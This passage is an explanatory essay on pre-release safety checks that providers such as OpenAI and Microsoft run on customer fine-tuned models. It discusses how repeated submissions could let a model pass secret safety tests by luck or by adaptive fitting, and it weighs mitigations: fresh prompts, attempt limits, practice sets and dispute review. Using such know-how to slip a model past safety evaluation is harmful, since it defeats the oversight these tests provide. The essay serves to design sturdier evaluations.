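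A drawback of fresh prompts is that each attempt gives a model another chance to pass by luck. If the provider reuses the same prompts and always takes the model's most likely answer, an unchanged model gets the same result every time. With fresh prompts, the provider can make lucky passes less likely by adding the new results to the old ones whenever a customer resubmits nearly the same training data.

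Evaluators of language models have found ways to make fresh test data routine, though *The reusable holdout* treats it as a costly last resort. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a system that builds a new private benchmark at regular intervals, such as every six months, and publishes each one after use. A provider could also replace its test prompts regularly and publish the old ones, which would let customers and researchers inspect them.

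Limiting attempts reduces k in the formula, and giving less detailed verdicts reduces b. Blum and Hardt call such restrictions poorly understood when competitions use them, but the formula shows why they help. Dwork and colleagues suggest SparseValidate, which restricts the number of failures as well as the total number of tests. After 100 pass-or-fail verdicts on 330 prompts, the formula's ordinary limit is 0.33. If the provider closes an account at its third failure, any customer still submitting has had at most two. That leaves 5,051 possible verdict histories instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the formula's limit falls to 0.14. A business that trains many models and rarely fails would hardly notice this rule, but an honest customer who needed several attempts to fix one model could lose access.

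### The cost to honest customers

The failed prompts and the model's answers would help an attacker, but they would also help an honest customer repair a model. OpenAI's guide suggests that customers retrain on the categories they failed, and points them to its Model Spec, a document of rules and examples for its models' behaviour, for ideas about what to add. Microsoft tells customers to review the training data and resubmit. Neither company's guidance offers customers those prompts or answers. If a model trained to process invoices fails for "violence", the customer can't tell whether the model has become dangerous, the grader has misjudged an answer or the test is faulty.

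In the forum thread *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, an OpenAI customer described a $500 job that OpenAI had blocked for "harassment". The data taught the model a specialised programming language and, according to the customer, contained no negative words. OpenAI's support team said there was no charge for the failed job, but the customer still had no working model. Without an example of the alleged harassment, the customer also had no way to find out whether the model did produce it.

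The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* could compare the failure with an earlier model that had passed with the same data, which a first-time customer could not have done. OpenAI advised waiting a day or two before retrying the job.

Checks on training data can be more open, because the customer already has the data. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes a message from Microsoft's data check that reports 70 violent examples and refers to their line numbers. Ayala's organisation needed those examples to train a classifier, so it could at least explain why it objected. A message about secret test prompts can't be this specific without revealing them.

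*LLM Olympiad* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in benchmarks, where open tests are easier to reproduce and closed ones are harder to prepare for. A provider can get some of both benefits by publishing a practice set drawn from the same source as its secret prompts, as in the adapted version of Thresholdout. Customers could then find and fix most problems themselves, and a large gap between the results on the two sets would suggest that someone had fitted a model to the practice set. With 330 prompts in each set and harm rates around 4%, the gap due to chance would usually be no more than 3 percentage points.

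A practice test has to resemble the real one to predict its result. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer ran a training file through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged hardly anything, but OpenAI's fine-tuning check still rejected the file. The customer asked whether there was a hidden threshold.

If a customer disputes a failure, a reviewer who can see the secret prompts could read the model's answers and uphold or reverse the verdict, which would reveal at most one more bit. The provider could also show the customer a few of the failed prompts and then retire them. If 1% of 10,000 jobs failed and the provider showed five prompts for each failed job, it would have to replace at most 500 prompts. The provider could also publish the size of its test and its measured false positive rate without revealing any prompts.
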